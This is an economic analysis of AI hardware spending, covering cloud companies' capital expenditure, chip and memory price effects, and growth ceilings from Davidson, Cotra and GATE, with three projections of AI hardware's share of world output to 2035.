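Goldman puts current AI revenue below its $300 billion threshold but rising fast. Cloud sales give a rough measure of that growth. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Microsoft's Azure and Google together sold about $39 billion more in cloud services than a year earlier, or $157 billion more at a yearly rate. Some of that increase is unrelated to AI, and some comes from AI developers spending their investors' money. The figure also leaves out Meta, which earns its return on AI mostly through better advertising.

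Even so, $157 billion is well above what the companies' 2025 spending would require. Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Alphabet had about $350 billion of capital expenditure that year, which would need $92 billion of yearly revenue on the same assumptions. Those investments may therefore pay off quite easily, but the ones planned for 2027 will need revenue to grow much faster.

### Two effects of recognition on the cost of money

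If investors came to believe in transformative AI, they would expect larger profits from hardware and want to finance more of it. But expected economic growth would also tend to raise interest rates, as Chow and colleagues argue, and heavier borrowing by companies would raise them further.

Higher rates would do little harm to investment in chips. If expected economic growth rose by 3 percentage points and the required return rose by the same amount, to 13%, the revenue needed on $1 trillion of chips would rise from $263 billion to $285 billion. Even if people expected growth of 30% a year and the required return rose by 28 points, to 38%, the revenue needed would be about $492 billion, less than twice the original $263 billion. Investors who expected such growth would surely also expect AI revenue to more than double.

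Very high rates would raise the yearly cost of long-lived assets more than that of chips. At a 38% return, chips would cost 1.8 times as much per year, while buildings and power supplies would cost 3.2 times as much. This would encourage companies to keep using old buildings and to choose power equipment that is cheap to buy, even if it is expensive to run. Such rates would also hurt house builders and indebted governments more than chip buyers.

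AI investment is still too small to have this effect by itself. At about $1 trillion, it uses around 3% of the world's yearly saving of roughly $30 trillion. At $10 trillion it would use a third, leaving much less for other borrowers unless people saved more. Brill sees no sign yet that AI borrowing has raised costs across the investment-grade market, although the Bank of England reports that weaker borrowers are paying more to refinance.

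### If revenue disappoints

One reason to expect cuts is that investors have already become less patient. Brill finds that lenders increasingly want faster repayment, more collateral and finished buildings instead of construction sites. Dubach's *AI Capex Arms Race* cites a calculation by the consultancy Bain that AI would need $2 trillion of revenue in 2030 to justify the spending, but would earn only $1.2 trillion even if customers adopted it very quickly. Goldman's strategists expect growth in the five companies' capital expenditure to slow from about 100% in 2026 to 54% in 2027 and 12% in 2028.

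Companies may keep spending because each fears falling behind its rivals more than it fears wasting money. Amazon told investors that its capital expenditure would rise significantly in 2027, even though its free cash flow is already deeply negative. Microsoft spent less than planned in the third quarter, but only because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. Companies would also find it hard to stop quickly, because they have signed leases and a growing share of their spending replaces short-lived chips.

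Rivalry gives companies a reason to spend, but they still need the money. If all outside finance had stopped in the third quarter of 2026, and the companies had not used their reserves, Amazon would have had to cut its capital expenditure by 43% to match its cash flow, while Microsoft would not have had to cut at all. Cuts across the four companies would have come to about $45 billion, or a fifth of their combined capital expenditure, since Microsoft's surplus could not be used to cover Amazon's shortfall.

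A disappointment would probably hit Oracle and the AI developers first, because they depend most on outside funding. The larger companies could keep spending for a while, but they would also lose revenue, since OpenAI and Anthropic are among their biggest customers. Rivalry therefore seems strong enough to keep the richest companies spending through a bad year, but it is much less likely to sustain growth of 50% a year without matching revenue.

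### What governments could add

A government can pay for hardware directly, promise to buy computing services, or guarantee companies' debts. A national AI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project or Apollo would cost about $130 billion a year, or 0.4% of today's American output of roughly $32 trillion. That is a sixth of what the five largest cloud companies are spending. If every government spent the same share of its country's output, the total would be about $440 billion.

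A national project of that size would matter a great deal to a single AI developer, but it would raise worldwide spending much less than another year of growth like 2026's. To exceed private spending, the American government would have to devote more than 2.5% of national output to AI hardware. It has devoted a far larger share to wars, though this displaced civilian production.

Government guarantees can support more spending with less money up front. If a guarantee lowered the required return from 10% to 5%, a $1 trillion investment would need $35 billion less revenue a year. A government promise to buy computing services for five years could do more, because it would remove much of the risk that customers never appear. In both cases, taxpayers would bear the losses if AI failed to pay off.

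Governments might also end up with those losses unintentionally. In *The Next Fannie Mae Is Made of GPUs*, Feeley (2026) argues that private lenders are relying on hardware that loses its value quickly and that Washington will eventually have to take over the risk. This is opinion, not a model-based forecast. A rescue after a crash would repay lenders for chips that companies had already bought, without adding any new ones. It could increase hardware spending only before the crash, if lenders expected a rescue and so took more risk.

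## What spending has done since 2022

Large cloud companies' capital expenditure in 2026 is on course to be almost five times its 2022 level. Davidson's 22% refers to world chip production, which has grown much more slowly.

Four measures of spending, in billions of dollars:

| Year | All chip sales | TSMC revenue | Nvidia data-centre revenue | Large cloud companies' capital expenditure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
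| 2022 | 574 | 76 | 15 | 159 |
| 2023 | 527 | 69 | 48 | 154 |
| 2024 | 631 | 90 | 115 | 241 |
| 2025 | 796 | 122 | 194 | 416 |
| 2026 (partly forecast) | 1,803 | 176 | – | 777 |
| 2027 (forecast) | 2,599 | – | – | about 1,100 |

World Semiconductor Trade Statistics (WSTS), a non-profit organisation of chip companies, compiles the sales totals. The 2024 total is from WSTS (2025), the 2025 total is from WSTS's *Global Semiconductor Market grows 26% in 2025 to $796B*, and the forecasts are from EconoTimes' *WSTS Sees Global Semiconductor Sales Near $2.6 Trillion in 2027* (2026). The capital expenditure series is from Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, which uses analysts' consensus for future years. TSMC's and Nvidia's figures are from their annual results, except TSMC's 2026 figure, which assumes the company grows by 44%, as it has forecast. Nvidia's financial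 year ends in January, so its $194 billion for 2025 includes January 2026.

Most of the chip sales for 2026 have already happened. Sales were $702 billion in the first half, according to WSTS's *Global Semiconductor Market records exceptional growth in Q2 2026* (2026), and $518 billion in the third quarter, according to Chen's *Global chip sales top US$500 billion in a single quarter* (2026). To reach the WSTS forecast, sales would need to grow 13% in the fourth quarter, after growing 24% in the third.

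TrendForce's total for cloud companies is larger than Vanguard's because it covers nine companies, including China's ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. In a forecast dated 14 October 2026 and reported by EconoTimes, TrendForce expected the nine to spend $957 billion in 2026, up 106%, and over $1.5 trillion in 2027, up another 60%. These increases are equivalent to continuous growth rates of 72% and 47% a year. S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) gives a 2027 total between TrendForce's and Vanguard's.

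Converted to continuous rates, yearly growth looks like this:

| Measure | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All chip sales | −9% | 18% | 23% | 82% | 37% |
| TSMC revenue | −9% | 26% | 31% | 36% | – |
| Nvidia data-centre revenue | 115% | 89% | 52% | – | – |
| Large cloud companies' capital expenditure | −3% | 45% | 55% | 62% | 35% |
| Computing power of AI chips sold | about 180% | about 92% | about 92% | about 92% | – |

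The last row uses Epoch AI's October 2026 estimate that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. That is 2.5-fold growth a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The estimate uses data up to mid-2026.

Since 2023, growth in cloud companies' spending has sped up while growth in computing power has slowed. In 2023 their total spending fell slightly but Nvidia's data-centre revenue more than tripled, so buyers must have shifted money from other things to AI processors. In 2026 cloud companies are spending far more, but a good part of the increase is due to higher prices.

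### Growth in the number of chips

Total chip sales are the measure closest to the one Davidson forecast, and in 2026 they are growing at about twice the top of his 10–40% range. But memory has become so expensive that sales are a poor guide to production. WSTS expects memory sales to rise 345% in 2026, to $1,023 billion, and sales of all other chips to rise from about $566 billion to $780 billion, a continuous growth rate of 32%.

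Most of the growth in memory sales must come from higher prices. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecasts that contract prices for server DRAM will rise about 270% in 2026, after a 64% rise in the second half of 2025, and that the supply of server memory, measured in bits, will grow 27% in 2027. If the supply of all memory had grown 27% in 2026, the average price would have risen 3.5-fold, and price would account for 84% of the growth in memory sales, measured in logarithms.

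Valuing the memory at its 2025 price gives a rough measure of how much more the chip industry produced:

- memory: $230 billion × 1.27 = $292 billion
- all other chips: $780 billion
- total: $1,072 billion, compared with $796 billion in 2025

This is growth of 35%, or a continuous rate of 30%, which is within Davidson's range. This estimate is probably still too high, because other chips have also become more expensive. If their prices rose 10%, the continuous rate falls to 23%.

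Other estimates are lower. In August, Gartner (2026), a research firm, forecast total chip revenue of about $1.55 trillion for the year, including $837 billion from memory, which leaves about $716 billion for other chips. If memory sales in 2025 were close to the WSTS figure, the forecast implies that sales of other chips are growing at a continuously compounded rate of about 21% a year. TechInsights' estimate of 11% in constant dollars is about 10% when continuously compounded.

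Even these rates may overstate growth in the number of chips, because newer chips tend to sell for more. TSMC's shipments, for example, fell from the equivalent of 15.3 million 12-inch wafers in 2022 to 12.9 million in 2024, according to its annual reports, while its revenue rose 19%.

Measured growth also depends on the starting year. Chip sales grew at a continuous rate of 11% a year from 2022 to 2025, but 21% a year from the low point in 2023 to 2025. Davidson's rate applies only after transformative AI is widely recognised, and recognition was still partial in late 2026, so none of these years is a clean test of it. The evidence gives little reason to raise the 22% rate, but production growth of 15% would fit the evidence about as well.

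### The AI 2027 compute forecast

Dean's April 2025 forecast covers only AI chips, so more of it can be checked directly. He measured compute in H100-equivalents, as Epoch AI does.

| Quantity | Dean's forecast | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Total AI compute at the end of 2025 | 18 million | About 20 million sold |
| AI compute produced in 2025 | 11 million | About 13 million sold |
| AI compute produced in 2026 | 25 million | About 33 million, if sales grow 2.5-fold |
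| AI data-centre spending in 2026 | $600 billion | Close to $1 trillion |
| Leading developer's compute spending in 2026 | $30 billion or $40 billion | $50 billion |

Epoch AI made the later estimates, except the last, which is Brockman's figure for OpenAI. Dean gives $30 billion in his breakdown of the leading developer's compute use and $40 billion in his financial projections.

Dean's forecast was more accurate about compute than about spending. Production in 2026 looks set to be about a third higher than he expected, and spending about two-thirds higher. That works out to about $30,000 per H100-equivalent produced, compared with $24,000 in his forecast. The two spending totals may not cover exactly the same things, so the 25% difference is approximate, but it fits a year in which memory and other parts became much more expensive.

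He expected production of 60 million H100-equivalents in 2027. If sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, they would reach about 83 million. His forecast would be right if growth slowed to about 1.8-fold, which is plausible now that memory and advanced wafers are scarce.

Dean's errors are small compared with those of the firms that track these markets. In October 2025, TrendForce's *CSP CapEx to Soar Past US$520 Billion in 2026* (2025) implied that the big cloud companies would increase their capital expenditure by about 24% in 2026. A month later, its *CSP CapEx Expected to Exceed US$600 Billion in 2026* (2025) put the increase at 40%. By May 2026, its *North American AI Data Center Expansion Drives 2026 CapEx* (2026) had raised the forecast from 61% to 79%, and TrendForce raised it again to 98% in August and 106% in October. Over this period TrendForce also added ByteDance to the group, which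 affects the dollar totals more than the growth rates.

In December 2025, WSTS expected chip sales of $975 billion in 2026. The total now looks likely to be $828 billion higher. Memory accounts for 88% of the difference, and logic chips, which include AI processors, account for only 9%. WSTS had therefore forecast logic sales fairly well but missed the rise in memory prices.

### Four explanations for the growth in AI spending

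AI spending has grown much faster than 22%. Davidson's rate may have been too low, AI may have taken capacity from other chips, prices may have risen, or spending may have started from such a small base that fast growth was easy. More than one of these can be true, but they imply different things about the next few years:

| Explanation | All chip production | AI chip production | AI hardware spending |
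|---|---|---|---|
| The assumed rate was too low | Grows well above 22% for years | Keeps growing fast | Keeps growing fast |
| Capacity was diverted | Stays near 22% or below | Slows towards the growth rate of all chips | Slows with production |
| Prices rose | Stays near 22% or below | Continues to grow as new factories open | Slows sharply, or falls, when shortages end |
| Spending started from a small base | Stays near 22% or below | Percentage growth falls gradually | Percentage growth falls gradually |

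To expand much faster than Davidson assumed, chipmakers would first have to buy much more equipment. In July 2026, the industry association SEMI (2026) forecast that sales of chipmaking equipment would rise 23.2% that year to $165.9 billion and reach $229 billion in 2028. This implies growth of 16% a year, continuously compounded, from 2026 to 2028.

Sales have since exceeded this. Equipment makers billed 45% more in the third quarter than a year earlier, according to SEMI (2026). But because the existing stock of equipment is large, buying 45% more might raise the yearly growth of chipmaking capacity only from, say, 10% to about 13%. Equipment orders could therefore support growth near Davidson's central rate, but they are far too small for total chip production to grow as fast as AI spending.

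TrendForce forecasts 27% more server memory in 2027, a continuous growth rate of 24% a year. Because manufacturers favour server memory over the rest of the memory market, this is also evidence against a higher growth rate for all chips. That explanation is the least supported of the four, but it would no longer be if equipment sales grew at 45% a year for another two or three years.

**Diversion.** Most of the growth in AI chip sales up to 2025 came from AI's rising share of all chip sales. In Davidson's background figures from the early 2020s, AI chips made up about $20 billion of $550 billion in sales. Gartner (2026) put sales of AI processors at over $200 billion in 2025, out of a total of $793 billion. AI sales grew about tenfold while the whole market grew 1.4-fold, so AI's share rose about sevenfold. Measured on a logarithmic scale, the rising share accounts for about five-sixths of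 the growth in AI sales.

AI's share of factory capacity is smaller than its share of sales. AI processors brought in a quarter of chip revenue in 2025, but the four large AI chip designers used only about 12% of advanced wafers, because each wafer of AI processors is worth so much. AI accounted for most of the industry's growth up to 2025, though sales of other chips also rose about 12% over the period.

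Memory makers have less room to divert output from other products to servers. TrendForce estimates that high-bandwidth memory and RDIMMs, the modules that hold a server's main memory, will take 51% of all DRAM bits in 2026. Even if phones and personal computers got none, the supply for servers could only about double without new production lines.

In August, Gartner forecast that AI data centres' share of chip revenue would rise from 36.5% in 2026 to 53% in 2030. This would add about 9 percentage points to the continuously compounded annual growth rate of AI chip sales, compared with more than 60 points between the early 2020s and 2025. Diversion of chip spending to AI can therefore account for much of the past growth and still contribute little from now on.

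TrendForce says it raised its 2027 growth forecast from 50% to 60% because it expects complete servers to cost more, shortages are pushing up quotes for components, and some suppliers want payment in advance. None of these means that cloud companies will receive more hardware. The extra 10 percentage points come to about $96 billion, based on 2026 spending.

Paying in advance also moves spending from one year to another. Suppose the nine companies would otherwise spend $1,481 billion in 2027 and $1,800 billion in 2028, an increase of 22%. If they pay $50 billion of the 2028 bill a year early, 2027 spending rises to $1,531 billion, 2028 spending drops to $1,750 billion, and growth in 2028 is only 14%, even though they receive the same hardware.

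The average price of an AI server is also rising. TrendForce forecasts that AI server sales will grow from about $479 billion in 2026 to nearly $920 billion in 2027, while the number shipped will rise by only about 36%. The average server would then cost about 41% more. Part of that increase reflects better hardware, since many buyers will be moving to racks that do more calculation. In 2025, before memory became so scarce, shipments rose 24% and revenue almost 48%, or about 19% per server, according to I-Connect007's *Strong Demand from CSPs and Sovereign Cloud to Drive Over 20% Growth*.

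TrendForce's estimates of memory spending suggest that price will matter even more to cloud companies in 2027. In August it expected memory to take 47% of their capital expenditure in 2026 and 68% in 2027. By October, TrendForce's *AI Server / Data Center* gave the 2027 share as over 60%. Using 47%, 60% and the October totals:

- memory in 2026: $957 billion × 0.47 = $450 billion
- memory in 2027: $1,531 billion × 0.60 = $919 billion
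- 27% more memory at 2026 prices: $450 billion × 1.27 = $571 billion
- extra cost from higher memory prices: $919 billion − $571 billion = $348 billion

On these figures, higher memory prices account for about three-fifths of the $574 billion increase in capital expenditure. Without them, spending would rise 24%, or 21% continuously compounded.

The 47% figure is hard to believe. It implies that nine companies will buy $450 billion of memory in one year, but 金融界's *TrendForce：预计2026年全球CSP资本支出总额逾9570亿美元 明年续增60%* (2026) reports that TrendForce values all the world's servers that year at about $639 billion. Some memory goes into separate storage systems, and some payments are for later delivery, but memory worth 70% as much as all servers would leave very little for processors.

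Company plans suggest a smaller role for prices, at least early in 2026. In May TrendForce attributed roughly $25 billion of Microsoft's planned $190 billion of spending to more expensive components. That was 13% of the total, or a little under a quarter of the increase from the year before. Memory prices continued to rise after May, so the share has probably grown. IEEE ComSoc's *Dell’Oro* (2026) reports that nearly all server makers gained from higher prices driven by memory in the first quarter, when the four largest American cloud companies increased their data-centre spending by 78%.

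If higher prices caused much of the boom, spending could fall without companies buying less hardware. Suppose memory accounts for $919 billion of the nine companies' $1,531 billion capital expenditure in 2027. If its price halved in 2028 and the companies bought the same equipment again, their capital expenditure would fall by 30%. Long-term contracts would probably spread the fall over several years, and companies might use the savings to buy more servers.

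Nvidia's data-centre revenue best fits the explanation that growth was fast because it started from a small base. Revenue rose by about $33 billion in 2023, $68 billion in 2024 and $79 billion in 2025, so the amount added each year kept increasing while the continuous growth rate fell from 115% to 52%.

Cloud companies' capital expenditure doesn't fit nearly as well. It rose by $87 billion in 2024, $175 billion in 2025 and $361 billion in 2026. The increase roughly doubled each year, and the growth rate rose even as the base grew. A small base made the spending easier to finance and let AI grow without taking much from the rest of the economy, but it can't explain why growth sped up.

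Analysts nevertheless expect growth to slow from 2027 because of the larger base. TrendForce said this in mid-2026, when it forecast 2027 spending of $1.3 trillion, and added that slower growth would not mean a decline in AI investment. IDC's *Servers Market Insights* also forecasts slower growth from 2027, after the server market grew 78% in 2025 to $453.5 billion.

Higher prices best explain the jump in chip sales in 2026, while AI's rising share of chip sales explains most of the earlier growth in AI chip sales. It is less clear how much prices contributed to the growth in cloud companies' spending in 2026, because those companies also bought many more servers. These explanations suggest that spending will grow more slowly after 2027 while computing power continues to rise quickly, since chips can improve without high prices or a further rise in AI's share.

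Forecasts for 2030 disagree about how far spending will slow. The analysts in Vanguard's series expect large cloud companies to spend about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and $1.2 trillion in 2030, growth of around 3% a year. IDC expects the server market alone to reach $1.58 trillion in 2030, growing 28.4% a year from 2025, or 25% continuously compounded. Both forecasts could be right only if other buyers took a much larger share of servers. The analysts' consensus is more doubtful than IDC's forecast, because analysts have raised their forecasts almost every time cloud companies reported their plans, and few have firm information about spending four years ahead.

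## Projecting the share of world output

The world is spending close to $1 trillion on AI chips and data centres in 2026, or almost 1% of gross world product. The time that share would take to reach a given level is:

T = ln(s₁ ÷ s₀) ÷ (g − g_Y)

Here s₀ and s₁ are the starting and final shares, and g and g_Y are the continuous growth rates of spending and world output. The share is spending divided by output, so it grows at the rate g − g_Y. For a rise from 1% to 10%, ln(s₁/s₀) is 2.30.

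| Growth of spending | Equivalent yearly change | Years from 1% to 10%, output growing 3% | Years from 1% to 10%, output growing 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22% | 25% | 12.1 | 19.2 |
| 40% | 49% | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| 47% | 60% | 5.2 | 6.2 |

The rate in the top row is Davidson's central estimate, and the rate in the bottom row is the increase that TrendForce forecasts for nine cloud companies in 2027. If output grows 3%, the two rates give answers seven years apart.

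The growth rates of spending and output must either both include inflation or both exclude it. Suppose spending grows 22% including inflation, output grows 3% excluding it, and inflation is 3%. Output including inflation then grows 6%, and putting 22% and 6% into the formula gives 14 years. Using 22% and 3% would wrongly give 12.

Davidson's 22% is growth in the number of chips, so it also needs adjusting for changes in their price. If the price of a chip of fixed quality rose 10% a year faster than other prices, the share of world output would grow 29% a year instead of 19% and reach 10% after about eight years. Yearly chip production would then be 5.7 times its starting level. At stable prices, the share would take 12 years to reach 10%, and production would by then be 14 times its starting level.

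If spending growth stays the same, faster economic growth means that spending takes longer to reach a given share of output, and that share is a much larger sum when it does. With output growing 3% a year, spending reaches 10% of output at about $16 trillion a year. With output growing 10% a year, it reaches that share seven years later, at about $75 trillion a year. In Davidson's model the delay doesn't occur, because chip production speeds up along with the economy. There is little sign of such a speed-up yet. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) finds that AI's effect on American productivity growth has been small so far.

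Spending growth could also slow well before the share reaches 10%. Suppose spending at first outgrows output by 44 percentage points, as in the bottom row of the table, but this lead shrinks steadily, halving every h years. The share then approaches a limit of s₀ × e^(0.44 × h ÷ ln 2):

| Time for the lead to halve | Highest share ever reached | Years from 1% to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 3.6% | Never |
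| 3 years | 6.7% | Never |
| 4 years | 12.7% | 13.7 |
| 5 years | 23.9% | 9.3 |

The growth rate of Nvidia's data-centre revenue fell by more than half in the two years after 2023, while that of cloud companies' capital expenditure rose. Starting from the same growth rate, a forecaster who used Nvidia's revenue to project how growth will change could conclude that hardware spending will never reach 4% of world output, while one who used cloud companies' capital expenditure could conclude that it will soon pass 10%.

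### Proposed ceilings

The lowest proposed limit comes from Bio Anchors, a forecasting framework that Cotra released as a draft report in 2020. According to Epoch AI's summary, Cotra assumed that nobody would spend more than 1% of the largest economy's output on a single training run, and cited megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project. She supposed that a government might spend 1% of national output a year for five years on an AI project, somewhat more than governments spent on earlier megaprojects. If the final training run accounts for a fifth of the project's total cost, it can cost 1% of one year's output.

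For the United States, that would be about $320 billion today. OpenAI's entire compute budget for 2026 is $50 billion, about a sixth of that amount. World spending on AI hardware is already about 3% of American output, but Cotra's limit applies only to a single training run.

Multinational companies could draw on more than one country's output, which would justify a higher limit. Cotra kept to national output because it offers more precedents. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that Cotra and Davidson predicted fairly accurately how fast willingness to spend would grow, and that their largest error was underestimating algorithmic progress. That supports Cotra's growth rate, but the limit remains untested. A government might not need to spend close to that limit. Epoch AI estimates that an American national project could carry out a training run of about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027,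 using a smaller share of national output each year than NASA did during Apollo.

In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson caps yearly spending on all computing hardware at 10% of gross world product. He starts from the roughly 60% of output that goes to wages. If AI came to do the work of human brains, people might pay a similar share to rent the chips it runs on. He lowers the 60% to 10% because running AI has other costs and a shortage of physical inputs might limit what people pay for AI.

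Davidson doesn't calculate the reduction from 60% to 10%, and his text still contains an earlier figure of 30%. He asks "Why 30%?" straight after giving the 10%, and a footnote uses 30% to estimate that the largest training run could take 3% of gross world product. The same calculation with the 10% ceiling gives 1%. Davidson puts Cotra's limit at 0.25%, so his own is four times as high with the 10% ceiling and twelve times as high with the 30% one.

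His argument is also about rent, while his ceiling is on purchases. Suppose chip owners collect 10% of world output in rent each year, need a 10% annual return, and lose 30% of their chips' value to wear each year. Their chips are then worth 10% ÷ (0.10 + 0.30) = 25% of output. If the stock of chips grows 3% a year, annual purchases are 33% of the stock's value, or about 8% of output. If the stock grows 22% a year, purchases are 52% of its value, or 13% of output. The same rent can therefore support more purchases during a rapid expansion than after it.

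A limit based on wages should also rise as AI takes over more work. If full automation justifies spending 10% of output, AI that can do 6% of tasks justifies about 0.6%, less than the world spends now. Any spending above that relies on expectations about later systems. Davidson keeps the limit fixed, but this matters little for his main results, because in the Full Takeoff Model AI usually automates all cognitive work before spending reaches 10%.

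GATE has no fixed ceiling on investment. Its planner chooses how much to invest, and in the published results it would spend 15–24% of world output on AI, including research, in the first year.

| Proposed figure | What it covers | Yearly amount today | Years to reach it from 1%, at 22% and at 47% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra: 1% of American output | One training run | $0.3 trillion | – |
| Davidson: 1% of world output | One training run | $1.1 trillion | – |
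| Davidson: 10% of world output | All computing hardware | $11 trillion | 12 and 5 |
| GATE with a research wedge and investor uncertainty: 15% | AI hardware and research | $16.5 trillion | 14 and 6 |
| GATE's default version: 24% | AI hardware and research | $26 trillion | 17 and 7 |
| Davidson's leftover figure: 30% | All computing hardware | $33 trillion | 18 and 8 |

The years are calculated with output growing 3% a year and each measure starting at 1%. At 47% growth, replacing Davidson's 10% ceiling with GATE's 24% adds only two years to the time needed to reach it. The growth rate therefore matters more than the choice of ceiling for a forecast of the next decade, though that choice matters much more for how large spending eventually becomes.

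### What would have to shrink

The world invests about 27% of its output, or roughly $30 trillion a year, in everything from houses to power stations. If AI hardware rose from 1% to 10% of output and total investment stayed at 27%, all other investment would have to fall from 26% to 17%. If other investment instead stayed at 26%, consumption by households and governments would have to fall from 73% to 64%.

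A falling share doesn't have to mean a falling amount, because the economy grows in the meantime. With output growing 3% a year:

| Change by the time AI hardware reaches 10% of output | Spending grows 22% (12 years) | Spending grows 47% (5 years) |
|---|---|---|
| World output | +44% | +17% |
| Other investment, if it gives up the whole 9 points | −6% | −24% |
| Consumption, if it gives up the whole 9 points | +26% | +3% |

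On the slower path, other investment stops growing for 12 years. On the faster path, it has to fall by about a quarter in five years, or consumption has to stay almost flat. Either would be hard to achieve without wartime controls or very high interest rates. Some other investment, particularly in electricity, can't shrink at all because data centres need it to run.

The United States already shows signs of crowding out, which happens when one kind of investment displaces another. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the Harvard economist Jason Furman (2026) puts American spending on data centres and the computers and communications equipment in them at about 2.5% of GDP, or $840 billion a year. All other private investment fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. Adjusted for construction costs, spending on non-residential building other than data centres and power fell 13% over the past year.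 Factory construction fell 22%, while power construction, which includes oil and gas, rose 6%.

The fall of 0.7 points is about half the size of the 1.3-point rise in data-centre spending above its earlier trend, but AI probably didn't cause all of the fall. Factory construction, for example, had been unusually high after the government began subsidising chip and battery plants. Furman argues that the AI boom contributes by adding demand to an economy already near full employment, so the Federal Reserve keeps interest rates higher, which holds back housing and other investment that depends on borrowing. In his simulation, the Fed's interest rate rises by about 0.35 percentage points, including the effect of higher share prices. That seems too small to explain a 13% fall in construction by itself.

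Even a record American boom would leave the world far below Davidson's ceiling. In Brookings' *The $10 trillion question*, Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh projects data-centre investment of $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032, an average of 3.63% of American GDP a year. That would be a larger share than the railway, highway and telecommunications booms took, but about $1.3 trillion a year is only around 1% of world output.

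### Share of output and contribution to growth

How much AI hardware adds to economic growth depends on both its share of output and how fast spending on it is rising:

contribution to growth = last year's share of output × yearly growth of spending

If spending on AI hardware is 1% of output and grows 25% a year, it contributes 0.25 percentage points to economic growth. At 10% of output, the same growth rate contributes 2.5 points. If spending then grew only 3% a year, in line with the economy, its contribution would fall to 0.3 points. Unless other spending made up the difference, economic growth could slow by more than two points while AI hardware's share of output stayed at its highest level ever.

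A category can make up a small share of GDP but account for most of its growth. Fortune (2025) reported Furman's calculation that information-processing equipment and software made up 4% of American GDP in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92% of its growth. The second number is large partly because the rest of the economy barely grew. If GDP grows 1% and a category with a 4% share grows 23%, that category contributes 0.92 points, or 92% of the total. Furman thought that without AI, lower interest rates and electricity prices might have let other sectors make up about half of the lost growth.

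His 92% also counts equipment regardless of where companies made it. GDP measures what a country produces, so an imported server adds to investment and subtracts the same amount as an import. For his November 2026 estimate, Furman used FRB/US, the Federal Reserve's model of the American economy, and assumed that 75% of the additional spending went on imports. The share is closer to 90% for computers and only about 10% for construction. By the third quarter of 2026, as shares of GDP:

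- data-centre spending above its 2015–2022 trend: 1.3%
- imported part: about 1.0%
- part produced in the United States: about 0.3%

In the simulation, the boom raised GDP by about 0.3% and lowered unemployment by about 0.1 percentage points. Including the rise in AI share prices, which makes people richer and more willing to spend, increases these effects to 0.6% and 0.3 points. If both the spending and the share-price gains disappeared, growth would be about half a point lower in the following year and a quarter of a point lower in the year after.

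More spending would increase these effects only gradually. If data-centre spending stayed at 1.6% of GDP above trend, the level it is on track to reach by the end of 2026, GDP would be 0.45% higher by the end of 2028 than without the boom. If it rose by another 0.5% of GDP each year, the gain would be 0.7%. Furman warns in *What If?* that the FRB/US model tends to show small responses and handles supply chains and the financial system poorly, so a crash could do more damage than the simulation suggests. The estimates also exclude any productivity gains from AI.

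The small effect on American GDP can't be applied to the world, because the world has no imports. What the United States buys from Taiwan, South Korea or Mexico counts as output in those countries. World GDP therefore includes all the spending, though part of it replaces other goods the same workers and factories could have made.

### Three projections to 2035

The three projections below are for the world's yearly spending on AI chips and data centres, in 2026 dollars. They start from $1 trillion in 2026, when world output is about $110 trillion. Growth rates are continuously compounded.

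| | Levelling off | Davidson's rate | Mobilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition by governments and investors in general | Not by 2035 | 2028 | 2027 |
| Growth of spending | 35% in 2027, 10% in 2028, then 3% | 35% in 2027, then 22% | 47% up to the ceiling, then in step with output |
| Growth of world output | 3% | 3% | 3% until 2030, then 10% |
| Ceiling | About 1.3% of world output, set by AI revenue | 10% of world output | 10% of world output |
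| Share in 2028 | 1.3% | 1.5% | 2.2% |
| Share in 2030 | 1.3% | 2.2% | 5.3% |
| Share in 2035 | 1.3% | 5.7% | 10% |
| Spending in 2035 | $1.9 trillion | $8.2 trillion | $20 trillion |
| Refuted by | A share above 1.5% or below 0.9% in 2030 | A share below 1.5% or above 3.8% in 2030 | Spending below $2 trillion in 2028 |

The 35% for 2027 is what analysts expect for the large cloud companies. Adjusting for general inflation would lower it by a few points, and much of the rest may come from rising memory prices.

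Those analysts expect something close to levelling off after 2027. Under this projection, spending totals $10.8 trillion for 2026–2032, similar to Van Nieuwerburgh's figure, though his may not include spending outside the United States. AI would still have to become a very large business, bringing in about $2.3 trillion a year by 2032 if equipment lasts five years and investors need a 10% return. The projection has a lower limit of 0.9% because spending could crash. If revenue fell far short and companies cut their spending below today's share of output, the projection would be wrong even though the boom had ended.

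With Davidson's rate, spending grows more slowly after recognition than in 2027, because less capacity is left to shift from phones and computers to AI. Recognition still keeps growth at 22%, when it would otherwise have fallen to 3%. On the same assumptions about costs, AI would need about $7.7 trillion of revenue in 2035, roughly a tenth of what the world's workers would then earn. Even if the whole increase in AI's share came out of other investment, that investment could still be about 7% higher than in 2026.

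The limits of 1.5% and 3.8% correspond to growth of 10% and 40% a year from 2027 to 2030, the ends of Davidson's range. A share below 1.5% would refute the projection, but it would count against his growth rate only if transformative AI had been widely recognised. If by 2030 governments had made no large appropriations for AI hardware and investors showed no sign of expecting transformative AI, his estimate would remain untested. A share above 3.8% would count against his estimate only if the number of chips had also grown that fast, because higher prices alone could raise spending.

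Mobilisation would require governments to treat AI hardware much as they treated weapons in the Second World War. Spending would reach the ceiling in 2032. If total investment stayed at 27% of output, other investment would then be 10% lower than in 2026, or 22% lower if the economy had not sped up. This projection is the hardest to believe because of chip supply. Spending could grow 47% a year for two or three years through higher prices and further diversion from other products, but after that most of the growth would have to come from factories that nobody has started building. The projection puts spending at about $2.6 trillion in 2028, so a total below $2 trillion that year would rule it out.
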